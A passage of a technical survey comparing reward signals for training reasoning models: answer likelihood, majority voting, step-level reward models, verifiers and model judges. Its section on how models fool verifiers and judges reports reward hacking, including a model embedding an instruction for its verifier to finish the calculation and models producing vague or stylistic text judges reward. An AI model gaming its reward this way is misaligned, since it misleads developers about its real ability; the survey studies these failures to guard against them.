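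The left-hand term is the variance from differences between chains, and it is the only variance the likelihood has. The check also has the other term, which comes from chance in sampling the answer. If the eight bus chains are equally likely, the variance is 0.246 for the check and 0.188 for the likelihood. Chain D accounts for about half of the difference, because $p(1-p)$ is largest for likelihoods near 0.5. When every chain has already stated its result, nearly all the likelihoods are close to 0 or 1, so there is little sampling noise to remove.

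When used to build preference pairs, the check therefore sometimes mislabels a chain because of chance in how its last few tokens were sampled. A developer could reduce these errors by sampling several answers after each chain, but the likelihood of the known answer directly gives the average that this sampling would estimate.

The equality holds only if exactly one wording counts as correct. To see how much this matters, Zhou and colleagues collected equivalent correct answers for a set of maths questions and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with and without them. Including the alternatives improved accuracy only slightly.

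The method also depends on a clean cut between chain and answer, because swapping in the reference answer can change how the tokenizer splits the neighbouring characters. The scored text then differs from anything the model would have written. Zhou and colleagues solved this by ending the chain just before the closing bracket of the tag that opens the answer. Training was less stable when they cut after the whole tag.

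VeriFree was compared with an answer check in which a small model judges whether two answers are equivalent. The training data were 61,000 short-answer questions from many subjects. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 59.8% on MMLU-Pro before training, 67.2% after training with VeriFree, and 65.9% after training with the check. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, it scored 38.0% with VeriFree and 37.1% with the check. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the two methods were within 0.3 points on both tests. The check's reward also included penalties for bad formatting and for answers of the wrong length, so the use of likelihood was not the only difference between the methods.

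#### Accuracy with a binary reward and with likelihoods

Kwiatkowski and colleagues ran a closer comparison, using the same online algorithm and 32 chains per question for every reward. Their binary reward is 1 for a correct sampled answer and 0 otherwise. They measured accuracy with both greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, and sampling, which picks tokens according to their probabilities. DeepScaleR is another set of maths problems. The figures are averages over two runs.

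| Model and data | Binary, greedy | Log-likelihood, greedy | Likelihood, greedy | Binary, sampled | Log-likelihood, sampled | Likelihood, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, MATH | 42.7 | 43.3 | 44.2 | 41.4 | 34.7 | 41.4 |
| Qwen 3B, MATH | 55.9 | 56.8 | 56.5 | 55.4 | 44.2 | 53.3 |
| Llama 3B, DeepScaleR | 28.6 | 32.4 | 31.8 | 28.5 | 18.0 | 28.5 |
| Qwen 3B, DeepScaleR | 38.3 | 37.9 | 38.7 | 38.6 | 25.8 | 36.8 |

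With greedy decoding, the likelihood beats the binary reward by 0.4 to 3.2 points. With sampling, the two are equal for Llama, and the likelihood is about two points worse for Qwen. Both rewards are meant to raise sampled accuracy, so lower variance brought no clear benefit here. It might matter more with fewer chains per question, because averaging over 32 chains already removes much of the noise.

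The log-likelihood reward does well with greedy decoding but scores 7 to 13 points lower than the binary reward with sampling. Suppose the correct answer is 35, and a model gives it a probability of 0.6 and gives 25 a probability of 0.4. The model is always right under greedy decoding but wrong 40% of the time under sampling. The log-likelihood encourages models to spread probability over several answers in this way because it heavily penalises a near-zero probability for the correct one. A binary reward is almost the same, on average, for a model that is wrong 99% of the time as for one that is always wrong.

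Using the log-likelihood as a reward risks the drop in sampled accuracy, but using it to rank chains does not, because it gives the same order as the likelihood. The comparison with the binary reward is more relevant. It suggests that, for short maths answers that a program can check, replacing the check with a likelihood changes accuracy by at most a few points.

### When the answer does not follow from the chain

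The reasoning in Chain D supports 35 more than any other number, but the chain's final answer is 25. A likelihood ranking does not detect this mismatch because it discards the chain's final answer. *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (Sun, Kao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Rita, a training method that takes both the reasoning and the final answer into account.

In their task, a model receives a photograph and a request for an object, such as something to hold soapy water while rinsing dishes. It reasons about which object would work, in this case a bucket, and then draws a box around it. The usual reward measures how much this box overlaps the correct one, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

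Such a reward is an answer check with partial credit, so a model can still earn it by being right for the wrong reason. Sun and colleagues trained a model with this reward and examined the 539 test images on which the box had become correct. The model named the wrong object in 85 of them (15.8%). Before this training, it named the wrong object in 6.5% of the images where its box was correct. These rates only approximate how often the reasoning was wrong, because Sun and colleagues judged it by the object label in the final answer and did not assess the chain's text.

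Rita adds a thinking reward $M$, the mean token probability of the reference answer after the chain. It also adds a consistency reward, $(o - 0.1)\,M$, where $o$ is the overlap between the model's own box and the correct one. If the chain supports the correct object but the box misses it, the consistency reward is negative. The table shows the total of the overlap, thinking and consistency rewards for four invented cases:

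| | Overlap of 0.8 | No overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Chain supports the correct answer ($M = 0.9$) | 2.33 | 0.81 |
| Chain gives it little support ($M = 0.2$) | 1.14 | 0.18 |

The penalty for a good chain followed by a wrong final answer is small, at 0.09. Most of the effect comes from the 0.63 bonus when the chain is good and the boxed answer is correct.

With the overlap reward alone, the 3-billion-parameter model named the correct object for 83.7% of ordinary requests. Adding the thinking reward raised this to 85.1%, and adding both new rewards raised it to 86.6%. Adding only the consistency reward lowered it from 83.7% to 83.1%. This may be because the formula gives the lowest consistency reward, among responses that miss the target, to those whose chains best support the correct answer, so on its own the reward discourages good reasoning.

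Sun and colleagues also tried computing the thinking reward from the model's own answer. That lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, while using the reference answer raised it by 1.4.

A developer building preference pairs faces a related choice when the best available chain ends in a wrong answer. If D is the chosen response in its original form, DPO makes the answer 25 more likely. Replacing 25 with 35 avoids that, but it may teach the model to give answers that don't follow from its reasoning. Zhou and colleagues raise this concern about LaTRO and JEPO, which train the model to give the reference answer after every chain. In their example, the reasoning arrives at 7 apples, but the correct answer is 6. VeriFree reduces this risk by weighting this part of the training by the answer's likelihood, which would be low after such a chain. A simpler safeguard for fixed pairs is to choose only from chains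 that pass the answer check, using likelihood to select among them.

### A graded answer check

Likelihoods can also make the answer check itself less strict. Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, score a model's answer by how likely the reference answer is after chains that lead to that answer. For a sampled answer $\hat a$ and chains $z_1$ to $z_M$, the score is

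$$\rho(\hat a, a) = \frac{\sum_{j} p(\hat a \mid x, z_j)\; p(a \mid x, z_j)}{\sum_{j} p(\hat a \mid x, z_j)}$$

This is an average of the answer likelihoods, with each chain weighted by how probable it makes $\hat a$. If 25 and 35 are the only possible answers to the bus problem, their probabilities add up to 1 after every chain. Then 35 scores 0.87 and 25 scores 0.10. The wrong answer's score comes mainly from chain D, after which both answers are plausible.

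On average, this score equals the expected result of an exact-match check. The eight chains together produce 35 with probability 0.44 and 25 with probability 0.56, and weighting the two scores by these probabilities gives 0.44 again. The score differs from the check only in how it distributes credit among individual answers.

The advantage is clearest for answers in words. When asked whether quantum physics is deterministic, a model gave 16 answers in ten different wordings, all meaning no. The reference answer was "No", so an exact match would have rejected most of them, but the conditional expectation reward was positive for all 16. This reward can also give credit to wrong answers. On a counting problem with the answer 14, the answer 13 scored 0.313 and 94 scored almost zero. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to 13 being numerically closer to 14, but the formula measures only whether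 the same chains make both answers likely. A wrong answer far from the right one would therefore still score well if the model often confused the two.

The score is assigned to the answer, so all chains with the same answer receive the same score. It cannot rank A above C, or D above the chains that made the common mistake. It could replace an answer check when building pairs, but would still need a tie-breaker.

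Xiao and colleagues compared the likelihood of the known answer with other rewards in online training, using Qwen3 base models. The figures are average accuracies over four maths tests and two general ones. The rule-based check recognises equivalent mathematical expressions.

| Reward | 4B, general data | 8B, general data | 4B, maths data | 8B, maths data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 46.5 | 49.5 | 40.5 | 44.7 |
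| Rule-based check | 47.6 | 51.7 | 47.7 | 51.1 |
| Answer likelihood (VeriFree) | 44.9 | 48.4 | 45.5 | 48.5 |
| Conditional expectation | 48.7 | 52.3 | 47.6 | 50.8 |
| Average of rule-based check and conditional expectation | 49.0 | 52.5 | 48.2 | 51.4 |

These results are less favourable to the answer likelihood than those of Zhou and colleagues. The likelihood did worse than the rule-based check in all four settings, and worse than even exact match on general data. Answer length may explain part of the difference. Zhou and colleagues kept only questions with very short answers, while Xiao and colleagues selected their general questions by subject and difficulty. Long answers make the likelihood a weak reward, but rankings based on its logarithm do not have this problem.

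In the maths results, exact match also scored 6 to 7 points below the rule-based check because it accepts only one form of an answer. Where a rule-based check exists, using a likelihood ranking instead provides a graded score but loses this tolerance for equivalent forms.

Conditional expectation takes more computation because the program must score each distinct answer after each chain. With 16 chains, training the 4-billion-parameter model on general data took 67 hours, compared with 45 for exact match and 59 for VeriFree. Using four chains in the formula cut the training time to 56 hours and lowered accuracy from 48.7% to 48.0%.

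### When the majority is right

Majority voting needs no reference answer, so it can use questions that nobody has solved, including new ones written by a model. With enough chains, the vote converges to the answer the model gives most often, even if that answer is wrong.

The correct answer can win with less than half of the votes if the wrong answers are scattered. If the five wrong bus chains had ended in 25, 25, 30, 55 and 75, then 35 would have won with three votes. Voting fails when many chains end in the same wrong answer, and on a question with only two possible answers, all the wrong chains do.

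More samples help majority voting only if the correct answer is already the most common. If the correct answer is 35, and the model gives it with probability 0.44 and otherwise gives 25, then 35 wins outright in 24% of votes with eight chains, but in only about 10% with a hundred. With an answer check, however, sampling more chains makes it more likely that at least one is right.

#### Preference pairs from votes

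*Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses voting to choose preference pairs. The method, ScPO, samples eight chains per question on maths problems. It pairs a randomly selected chain with the most common answer, as the preferred response, with a chain with the least common answer, as the rejected one. It keeps the pair only if the most common answer has at least half of the votes, and weights it in training by the difference in votes between the two answers divided by the number of chains. The bus problem would pass this filter, and its backwards pair would have a weight of 2/8, a quarter of the full weight.

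Prasad and colleagues compared this with answer-checked pairs, using the method of Pang and colleagues on the same starting model, Llama-3 8B. The table shows greedy accuracy.

| Pairs | GSM8K, round 1 | GSM8K, round 2 | MATH, round 1 | MATH, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 61.0 | 63.9 | 17.4 | 19.7 |
| Answer check | 61.4 | 64.3 | 18.6 | 20.3 |
| Answer check where possible, voting for new questions | 63.6 | 66.6 | 19.9 | 20.5 |

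Before training, the model solved 41.2% of GSM8K and 14.5% of MATH. Majority voting stayed within 1.3 points of checking the final answer throughout, without using any reference answers. Extra model-written questions made up for some of its disadvantage. On MATH, only about 600 of the 6,700 original training problems passed the filter in the first round, and the model-written questions added about 1,200 more. The combined method was the most accurate, which suggests that votes are most useful for extending a labelled dataset.

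The weights helped as well. Without them, first-round accuracy was 2.5 points lower on GSM8K and 1.4 points lower on MATH. The minimum share of votes involves a trade-off, which Prasad and colleagues measured on MATH by using the reference answers to see how much more often chosen chains were correct than rejected ones:

| Minimum share of votes | Chosen minus rejected accuracy (points) | Training pairs | Accuracy after training |
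|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 6,700 | 15.4 |
| 30% | 44 | 2,400 | 16.3 |
| 50% | 57 | 1,800 | 17.4 |
| 70% | 68 | 700 | 14.8 |

A stricter minimum gave more reliable pairs, but a minimum of 70% left too few of them. A minimum score gap for likelihood-ranked pairs would probably involve the same trade-off.

#### Repeated rounds and collapse

Training on votes makes a model's answers more consistent. Prasad and colleagues found that the share of votes for the winning answer rose with every round of training on all their datasets. Single-answer accuracy rose too, but the accuracy of a majority vote over eight answers at test time fell between the first and second rounds, from 71.5% to 71.1% on GSM8K and from 25.7% to 24.6% on MATH. A third round brought minimal gains.

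Repeated training on majority-vote answers can reinforce errors. Suppose each round trains the model until its chance of giving an answer equals that answer's chance of winning a majority vote among eight samples, with ties split evenly. If the correct answer starts at 44% and a single wrong answer has the rest, the chance of a correct answer falls to 37%, then 23%, then 6%. If it starts at 56%, it rises to 63%, then 77%, then 94%. Voting therefore raises accuracy on questions the model mostly gets right and lowers it on the others. Average accuracy can rise as long as there are more questions of the first kind.

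A stricter filter offers limited protection. For the second round on GSM8K, Prasad and colleagues required at least 70% of the votes, which means six out of eight. That would exclude the original five-to-three vote, but once the wrong answer has a probability of 63%, it gets at least six votes 38% of the time. After enough rounds, all the chains agree, and the question no longer provides pairs.

In a more recent review, Kwiatkowski and colleagues raise the same concern about rewards based on a model's own confidence, entropy or diversity. They conclude that such rewards generally cannot beat those based on true correctness unless the model already produces correct answers often enough. They also conclude that these rewards tend to lead to a loss of diversity or to reward hacking, which means raising the score without improving the answers. Majority votes also come from the model itself, but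 the review does not test them.

Training with reference answers can also reduce variety. In the online and semi-online runs of Lanchantin and colleagues, the entropy of the model's next-token predictions fell sharply on maths problems, even though they chose the preference pairs by checking answers. They added a reward for entropy but could not keep it stable. Unlike voting, which concentrates the model on whatever answer was most common at the start, the check concentrates it on correct answers.

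#### Both rules on the same training questions

Yang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Probability-Consistent Preference Optimization for Enhanced LLM Reasoning*, compared preference pairs built by checking the final answer with pairs built by majority voting. They ran the comparison on four models, using the same 30,000 maths questions and 16 chains per question. They also tested their own method, PCPO, which adds a tie-breaker to the answer check.

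For each wrong chain, PCPO first finds the right chains whose text is most similar. It then matches the tokens that the two chains share and compares the probability of each token in the two contexts. A matched token scores

$$\exp\big(-|\log p_c - \log p_r|\big)$$

where $p_c$ and $p_r$ are its probabilities in the right and the wrong chain. The score is 1 if they are equal and falls as they move apart. PCPO adds up the scores, divides by the length of the wrong chain and keeps the right chain with the highest total. In the bus problem, it might pair D with A, since both note that 25 passengers stay on and 10 get on. Training would then focus on the missing addition. This score uses the probabilities of the chains' own tokens, so unlike the answer likelihood it does not measure how well a chain supports 35.

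The table shows greedy accuracy after two rounds.

| Starting model | GSM8K, check | GSM8K, voting | GSM8K, PCPO | MATH-500, check | MATH-500, voting | MATH-500, PCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 81.1 | 81.6 | 82.8 | 30.6 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Mathstral-7B | 87.7 | 87.6 | 89.0 | 58.4 | 60.4 | 61.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 92.3 | 92.3 | 92.6 | 77.6 | 76.8 | 78.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 92.7 | 93.1 | 93.3 | 79.8 | 80.8 | 81.4 |

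Voting did at least as well as the answer check in six of the eight comparisons, though votes are unlikely to be better labels than reference answers. These models already solved most GSM8K problems, so the majority was probably right on many of the training questions. Voting also weights its pairs by their margin. The remaining differences are small for tests of about 1,300 and 500 questions.

PCPO beat the better of the other two rules in every row, by 0.2 to 1.4 points. Part of this gain comes from its loss, which gives more weight to pairs with a high score. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each of the three sets of pairs with ordinary DPO, PCPO's lead shrank to 0.2 points on both tests. Choosing carefully among right chains seems to help only a little on maths problems. Information gain likewise added only a point or two to answer-checked pairs in CoME.

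None of these experiments applies all three rules to the same chains. The PCPO comparison has no version that ranks by answer likelihood, CoME has none that uses votes, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared rewards in online training instead of preference pairs. A direct test would only need to label one set of sampled chains by all three rules, using questions that the starting model often gets wrong, because the labels would differ most on those questions.

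## Compared with reward models and model judges

Reward models and model judges can evaluate a chain's reasoning, so unlike an answer check or a majority vote, they can penalize a wrong step even when the final answer is correct. In the bus problem, where 20 of 45 passengers get off and 10 get on, a chain might contain the false step that 10 get off and nobody gets on, yet still reach the right answer, 45 − 10 = 35.

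Four kinds of model could score this chain:

- A whole-response reward model, also called an outcome reward model, gives the response a single number. To train one for maths, a developer can sample solutions, mark each right or wrong with an answer check, and have the model predict the mark. Those labels would count the careless chain as correct.
- A step-level reward model, or process reward model, scores every step. A program then takes the lowest score or multiplies them all. Steps scoring 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 give the chain 0.2 by the first method and 0.16 by the second.
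- A trained verifier decides whether the chain's final answer means the same as the reference answer. It would accept 35 however the chain got there.
- A prompted judge is a general language model with instructions to rate one response or compare two. Rating eight chains takes eight calls, while comparing every pair takes 28.

Answer likelihood would probably also miss the mistake, because the text "45 − 10 = 35" makes 35 very likely.

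### Step scores from sampled completions

Step-level reward models first relied on human labels. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2024) released PRM800K, a dataset of 800,000 such labels. The paper's step-level model solved 78% of a sample of problems from the MATH test set, and training on step labels worked significantly better than training on final outcomes.

Human labels for each step are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaces the human labellers with sampling. To label a step, a language model called the completer continues the solution from that point several times, and a program counts how many continuations reach the reference answer. The soft label is the fraction that do, so six out of eight gives 0.75. The hard label is 1 if at least one does.

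The soft label is closely related to the answer likelihood. If $z_{\le i}$ is the chain up to step $i$ and $w$ is a possible continuation, the soft label estimates

$$v(z_{\le i}) = \sum_w \pi(w \mid x, z_{\le i})\; p(a \mid x, z_{\le i}, w)$$

This is the answer likelihood averaged over the ways in which the completer, $\pi$, might finish the reasoning. The two scores are the same at the end of a chain, where nothing is left to finish, if the completer is also the scorer. Earlier in the chain they can differ widely. After "20 passengers get off", a model might give 35 a probability of 0.2 if it has to answer immediately, yet reach 35 in seven of eight continuations. The stage-by-stage gains in CoME use the likelihood of an immediate answer, which takes much less compute. Labelling a ten-step chain with eight completions per step requires generating 80 continuations, while computing the likelihood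 after each step takes ten forward passes.

Math-Shepherd worked well for its time. When it chose among 256 solutions from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, 44.5% of its choices on MATH-500 were correct, compared with 40.4% for a whole-response reward model and 39.4% for majority voting. When used as the reward in reinforcement learning, it raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, compared with 31.3% for a whole-response reward model.

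On one exam problem, the whole-response model scored a wrong solution 0.84 and a correct one 0.73. Math-Shepherd scored the wrong solution's faulty second step only 0.53, and later steps 0.38.

The labels contain errors because a completer can recover from a wrong step. Wang and colleagues checked 160 steps by hand and found that hard labels were 86% accurate with four completions and less accurate with more. If the completer recovers from a mistake 10% of the time, a wrong step has a 34% chance of a positive label with four completions and a 57% chance with eight.

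### Training labels since Math-Shepherd

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that the chance of reaching the right answer is a flawed measure of a step's correctness even without noise, because it predicts what comes next instead of assessing the step itself. The same objection applies to answer likelihood, since a chain that states the correct answer, 35, without any working makes that answer very likely.

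They trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on three kinds of step labels and tested them in two ways. In ProcessBench, a set of maths solutions, the model must find the first wrong step or report that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on solutions with errors and its accuracy on solutions without errors. In the other test, the reward model chooses the best of eight sampled solutions, and the score is how often its choice has the right final answer.

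| Source of step labels | Training solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-eight accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Prompted judge, same solutions | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The two tests rank the labels in opposite orders. A model that detects a flaw in a chain with a correct answer does better on ProcessBench, but it may reject that chain in the best-of-eight test and lose a point. But the accuracy differences are small, and majority voting scored higher than all three models, at 66.2%.

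Zhang and colleagues then kept a solution only if the judge and the sampled completions agreed on where the first error was, which left about 40% of the data. Training on this smaller set worked about as well as training on all the judge's labels, and much better than training on all the labels from completions. Their released 7-billion-parameter model, which used this filter, reached an F1 of 73.5 and a best-of-eight accuracy of 67.6%.

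The filter also helped models find errors in chains that reach the correct answer. ProcessBench has 259 such solutions to olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. Math-Shepherd's model located the error in 14.7% of them, a model trained on human labels in 28.2%, and the one trained on filtered labels in 56.0%. A 72-billion-parameter version reached 64.5%, so even a good step-level model misses many of these errors.

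Other methods reduce the computation needed to produce the labels or do without them. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how OmegaPRM uses binary search to find the first wrong step. In a 16-step chain, it samples completions from about four positions instead of 16. *SCAN* (2025) addresses both the computation required for sampled labels and the noise in them. *StepWiser* (2025) trains a generative judge that evaluates a chain in coherent chunks. The step labels used for training still depend on verified final answers.

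*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses neither step labels nor reference answers, and its models are competitive with several trained on human labels. However, that comparison used best-of-eight selection, which is a poor test of whether a model can find wrong steps.

### Trained verifiers and the RLPR comparison

Trained verifiers address a different problem, which is that fixed rules reject correct answers in unfamiliar wording. General-Reasoner, a model trained with online reinforcement learning on questions from many subjects, gets its rewards from a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier trained on judgments from Google's Gemini 2.0.

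Yu and colleagues compared General-Reasoner with their own method, RLPR, which rewards the mean token probability of the reference answer. All the models in the table started from Qwen2.5-7B. WebInstruct is a held-out part of the general question collection, and GPQA refers to the GPQA Diamond subset.

| Reward | Average | MATH-500 | Minerva | AIME24 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | WebInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
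| None (before training) | 40.9 | 63.0 | 37.6 | 6.5 | 41.4 | 45.3 | 32.4 | 60.4 |
| Answer likelihood (VeriFree) | 49.4 | 73.5 | 49.0 | 12.5 | 47.6 | 53.8 | 36.7 | 72.5 |
| Trained verifier (General-Reasoner) | 52.0 | 77.0 | 51.7 | 16.0 | 52.1 | 55.4 | 37.4 | 74.5 |
| Rule-based check | 52.6 | 76.5 | 54.9 | 17.7 | 52.2 | 55.1 | 36.2 | 75.3 |
| Mean answer probability (RLPR) | 53.6 | 78.0 | 56.5 | 16.3 | 55.4 | 56.0 | 37.6 | 75.5 |

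RLPR leads General-Reasoner on every test, but TheoremQA and Minerva account for nearly three quarters of its 1.6-point average advantage. The difference is at most 1 point on each of the other five tests. Yu and colleagues report no error bars.

The two models also differ in more than the reward. RLPR took General-Reasoner's question collection, removed the maths questions and used GPT-4.1 to filter out easy ones, which left 77,000. It also discarded questions whose scores varied little during training. VeriFree's low average may also reflect more than the reward. RLPR reproduced VeriFree with VeriFree's prompt, which gave better results than RLPR's own, and VeriFree uses only questions with very short answers.

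The rule-based check is the closest comparison because it used the same question collection. RLPR beats it by an average of 1.0 point on Qwen, 0.7 on Gemma and 3.8 on Llama. These results suggest that mean answer probability can replace a small verifier without losing accuracy. But they come from online training with the mean, so they are weaker evidence about preference pairs ranked by the full likelihood.

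Yu and colleagues measured ranking directly with AUC. For a model that outputs only yes or no, AUC is the average of the share of right answers it accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects, so random guessing would score about 0.5. The verifier scored 0.69 on general questions and 0.92 on maths questions, while the rules scored 0.61 and 0.95. The mean answer probability beat the verifier by at least 2% on maths and 20% on general questions.

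A language model verifier can still be far better than rules. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to answer factual questions or admit that it did not know. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for admitting ignorance and −1 for a wrong answer. When a rule-based check judged the answers, the trained model almost always declined to answer, and its truthfulness score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was −3.6. When a language model judged them, the score was 37.2. The rules probably rejected so many correct answers that were worded differently that attempting an answer rarely brought a higher reward than declining.

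### Self-rewarding models and stronger judges

In each round, a self-rewarding language model writes several responses to a prompt, rates them by written criteria, and trains with DPO on pairs of high-rated and low-rated responses. The updated model then writes and rates the next set. This method needs no reference answers or second model, and the model's ratings may improve along with its responses. But if the model makes a mistake because it misinterprets the problem, it will often fail to detect the mistake when it rates the solution. DPO then reinforces the mistake, much as repeated majority voting can.

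In COALITION, an 8-billion-parameter judge chose worse pairs than answer likelihood did. Part of that gap may arise because the likelihood ranking uses the reference answer, while a judge has to work out that information itself. Small judges also have trouble finding errors, as did much larger chat models in Zhang and colleagues' ProcessBench results. In the table below, the middle columns cover the Omni-MATH problems, and the last column gives the average F1 over four sets of problems.

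| Model | First error located | Flawless solutions accepted | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | 19.0% | 96.3% | 45.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 28.2% | 90.5% | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 36.6% | 90.9% | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o | 45.2% | 65.6% | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 55.7% | 68.0% | 71.5 |
| Step-level reward model, 7B | 55.2% | 83.0% | 73.5 |
| o1-mini | 74.8% | 91.7% | 87.9 |

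The three open chat models accepted nearly every error-free solution but found the error in fewer than 40% of the flawed ones. A judge like this will often approve both chains in a pair, and its preference between them is then weak evidence of which has the better reasoning. QwQ and o1-mini, which reason at length before answering, did much better. Both are from 2024, and reasoning models have improved a great deal since.

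More recent results confirm that strong judges can rank solutions well. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) had models choose among sampled solutions without seeing reference answers. On problems from AIME, a US maths competition, accuracy was 71.5% without selection, 83.3% when a judge rated each solution separately, and 90.0% with the paper's own method. On HMMT, another competition, the figures were 52.0%, 63.5% and 73.3%. The paper's method used twice as many verification calls as the separate ratings.

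The poor results with small judges therefore don't carry over to current judges. However, these tests measure how often a judge picks a solution with the right answer, and a developer who has reference answers can find those solutions with a simple check. A strong judge is more useful for comparing chains that all end correctly, and ProcessBench is the more relevant test of that ability. Yang and colleagues also recommend in their survey reporting step-level scores alongside final-answer accuracy, because the two measure different abilities.

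### How models fool verifiers and judges

A model trained against a judge can learn to produce whatever the judge rewards. *NOVER* describes several cases from online training on WebInstruct. With a lenient prompt, the judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave credit for responses that offered rough ideas instead of a precise answer. The 7-billion-parameter model learned to write such responses, and its accuracy fell from 20.7% to 3.8%. With a stricter prompt, the judge gave so few rewards that training became unstable. The 7-billion-parameter model ended at 21.6%, and a 3-billion-parameter model failed to train.

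General-Reasoner's verifier had a different weakness. The model learned to write only the first steps of a solution, followed by an instruction for the verifier to complete the calculation. The verifier solved the problem and gave the model credit for the answer. The larger model reached 30.0% accuracy when trained with this verifier, compared with 36.6% when trained with *NOVER*'s own likelihood-based reward. This exploit is not inevitable, since General-Reasoner improved on all seven tests in the RLPR comparison with the same verifier. The *NOVER* runs used only 2,000 training questions, which may have made a difference.

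Judges can also mistake a style of writing for careful reasoning. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), one version of Qwen3-8B was trained on GPT-4o-mini's ratings of its reasoning, and another on deterministic checks. The judge-trained version often wrote informal "thinking-out-loud" text, and the paper suggests that the judge rewarded self-questioning over factual accuracy. When GPT-4o rated the reasoning of both versions, the judge-trained one averaged 2.25 and the other 3.42. Calling the judge added about 25% to the training time.

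Lu, Zhu and Yu (2026), in *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, list other known biases. Judges tend to favour their own text, and their verdicts can depend on the order of the responses or on superficial formatting. A developer can reduce the effect of order by running each comparison in both orders and discarding pairs on which the verdict changes.

Using the same family of judges for training and evaluation can hide these problems. Yang and colleagues call this a circular test and recommend evaluating with a different judge, human ratings or an objective check. Wei and colleagues regraded their model's answers with judges from three families and got truthfulness scores from 35.6 to 39.7, so their main result does not depend on one judge's preferences.

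Whole-response and step-level reward models may also need retraining if they label pairs over several rounds while the model improves. Wang and colleagues found that a small reward model choosing among a larger model's solutions did worse than majority voting. After reinforcement learning had improved the Mistral model, Math-Shepherd's choices on MATH-500 were also less accurate than majority voting, at 41.1% compared with 42.3%.

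A model can also exploit answer likelihood, for example by leaking the answer in the chain or by writing garbled or nearly empty chains, as in *NOVER*'s less stable runs. It has less opportunity to learn any of these exploits from fixed preference pairs than from online training.

### Combining a judge with answer likelihood

Zhang and colleagues' agreement filter is the strongest evidence for combining answer likelihood with a judge's scores, because the sampled completions it uses estimate an average answer likelihood. The judge catches wrong steps that the completer recovered from, and the completions reveal errors that the judge missed. In COALITION, a likelihood filter also improved the results from judge-labelled pairs.

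Lu and colleagues combine a verifier with token probabilities to decide how much each solution should count in DPO. Their verifier compares a solution with a written reference solution and scores six kinds of error, such as missing steps, contradictions and a wrong final answer. A weighted sum of these gives a "wrongness" score. The raw weight of a solution is

$$w = \text{wrongness} + (1 - c) + \frac{\text{PPL}}{100}$$

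where $c$ is a measure of the model's confidence in the final answer and PPL is the perplexity of the whole solution. The confidence appears to concern the solution's own answer, not the reference answer, so the two agree only when the solution is right.

The formula can give unusual wording more influence than errors. Perplexities in their data typically run from 5 to 150, so the last term ranges from 0.05 to 1.5, while wrongness cannot exceed 1 if each error score runs from 0 to 1. With equal confidence, a nearly sound solution with a wrongness of 0.2 and a perplexity of 120 would get more weight than a badly flawed one with a wrongness of 0.8 and a perplexity of 10. They nevertheless report that 1.5-billion-parameter models trained this way did better on GSM8K and MATH than models trained with uniformly weighted DPO.

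Combining reward signals does not always help. Wei and colleagues added a reward for reasoning quality to their reward for truthful answers. The best of the three formulas they tried raised the reasoning score from 56.6% to 59.1% but lowered truthfulness from 37.2 to 36.1, and the other two lowered both scores. Yu and colleagues combined mean answer probability with a rule-based check on maths data. The combination scored higher than the check alone on TheoremQA (48.8% against 44.8%) but lower on Minerva (49.0% against 50.0%).

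### Choosing a rule

| Rule | What it needs to score a chain | Wrong steps before a right answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer likelihood | Reference answer and a language model | Count only if they make the answer less likely | Rewards unsupported statements of the answer |
| Trained verifier | Reference answer and a model trained to compare answers | Ignored | The response can manipulate it |
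| Whole-response reward model | Model trained on labelled responses | Often missed | Less reliable when the writer is stronger |
| Step-level reward model | Model trained on step labels | Good models find about half on hard problems | Costly labels, or noisy ones from completions |
| Prompted judge | Capable general model | Strong judges find most errors | Style and vagueness can mislead it |

Answer likelihood is a good choice when there are many reference answers, no reliable rule for comparing them and little money for a second model. It works best when flawed reasoning seldom leads to the right answer and the reference answer's wording is fairly predictable. It can also rank chains when none of them reaches the correct answer, which a verifier cannot do.

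A trained verifier is better than likelihood ranking when correct answers vary widely in wording and only the final answer matters. If a rule can recognise equivalent answers, as in much of maths, it takes less compute than either method and is harder to fool.

For multiple-choice questions and other tasks where lucky guesses are common, a step-level reward model or a strong judge is better because the reasoning needs to be checked separately from the answer. The step-level model needs less compute for large numbers of maths solutions similar to its training data, while the judge can handle other subjects and can read a reference answer if there is one. A developer who can run the judge on only some chains could use it on those that pass an answer check, since the rules that need less compute cannot separate these chains by the soundness of their steps.

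Answer likelihood and verifiers both need reference answers. Without them, a strong judge or a reward model is the natural choice, though majority voting takes less compute and works for questions that the model generating the chains usually gets right. A whole-response reward model also suits open-ended requests, where the quality of the reply matters more than any single answer.
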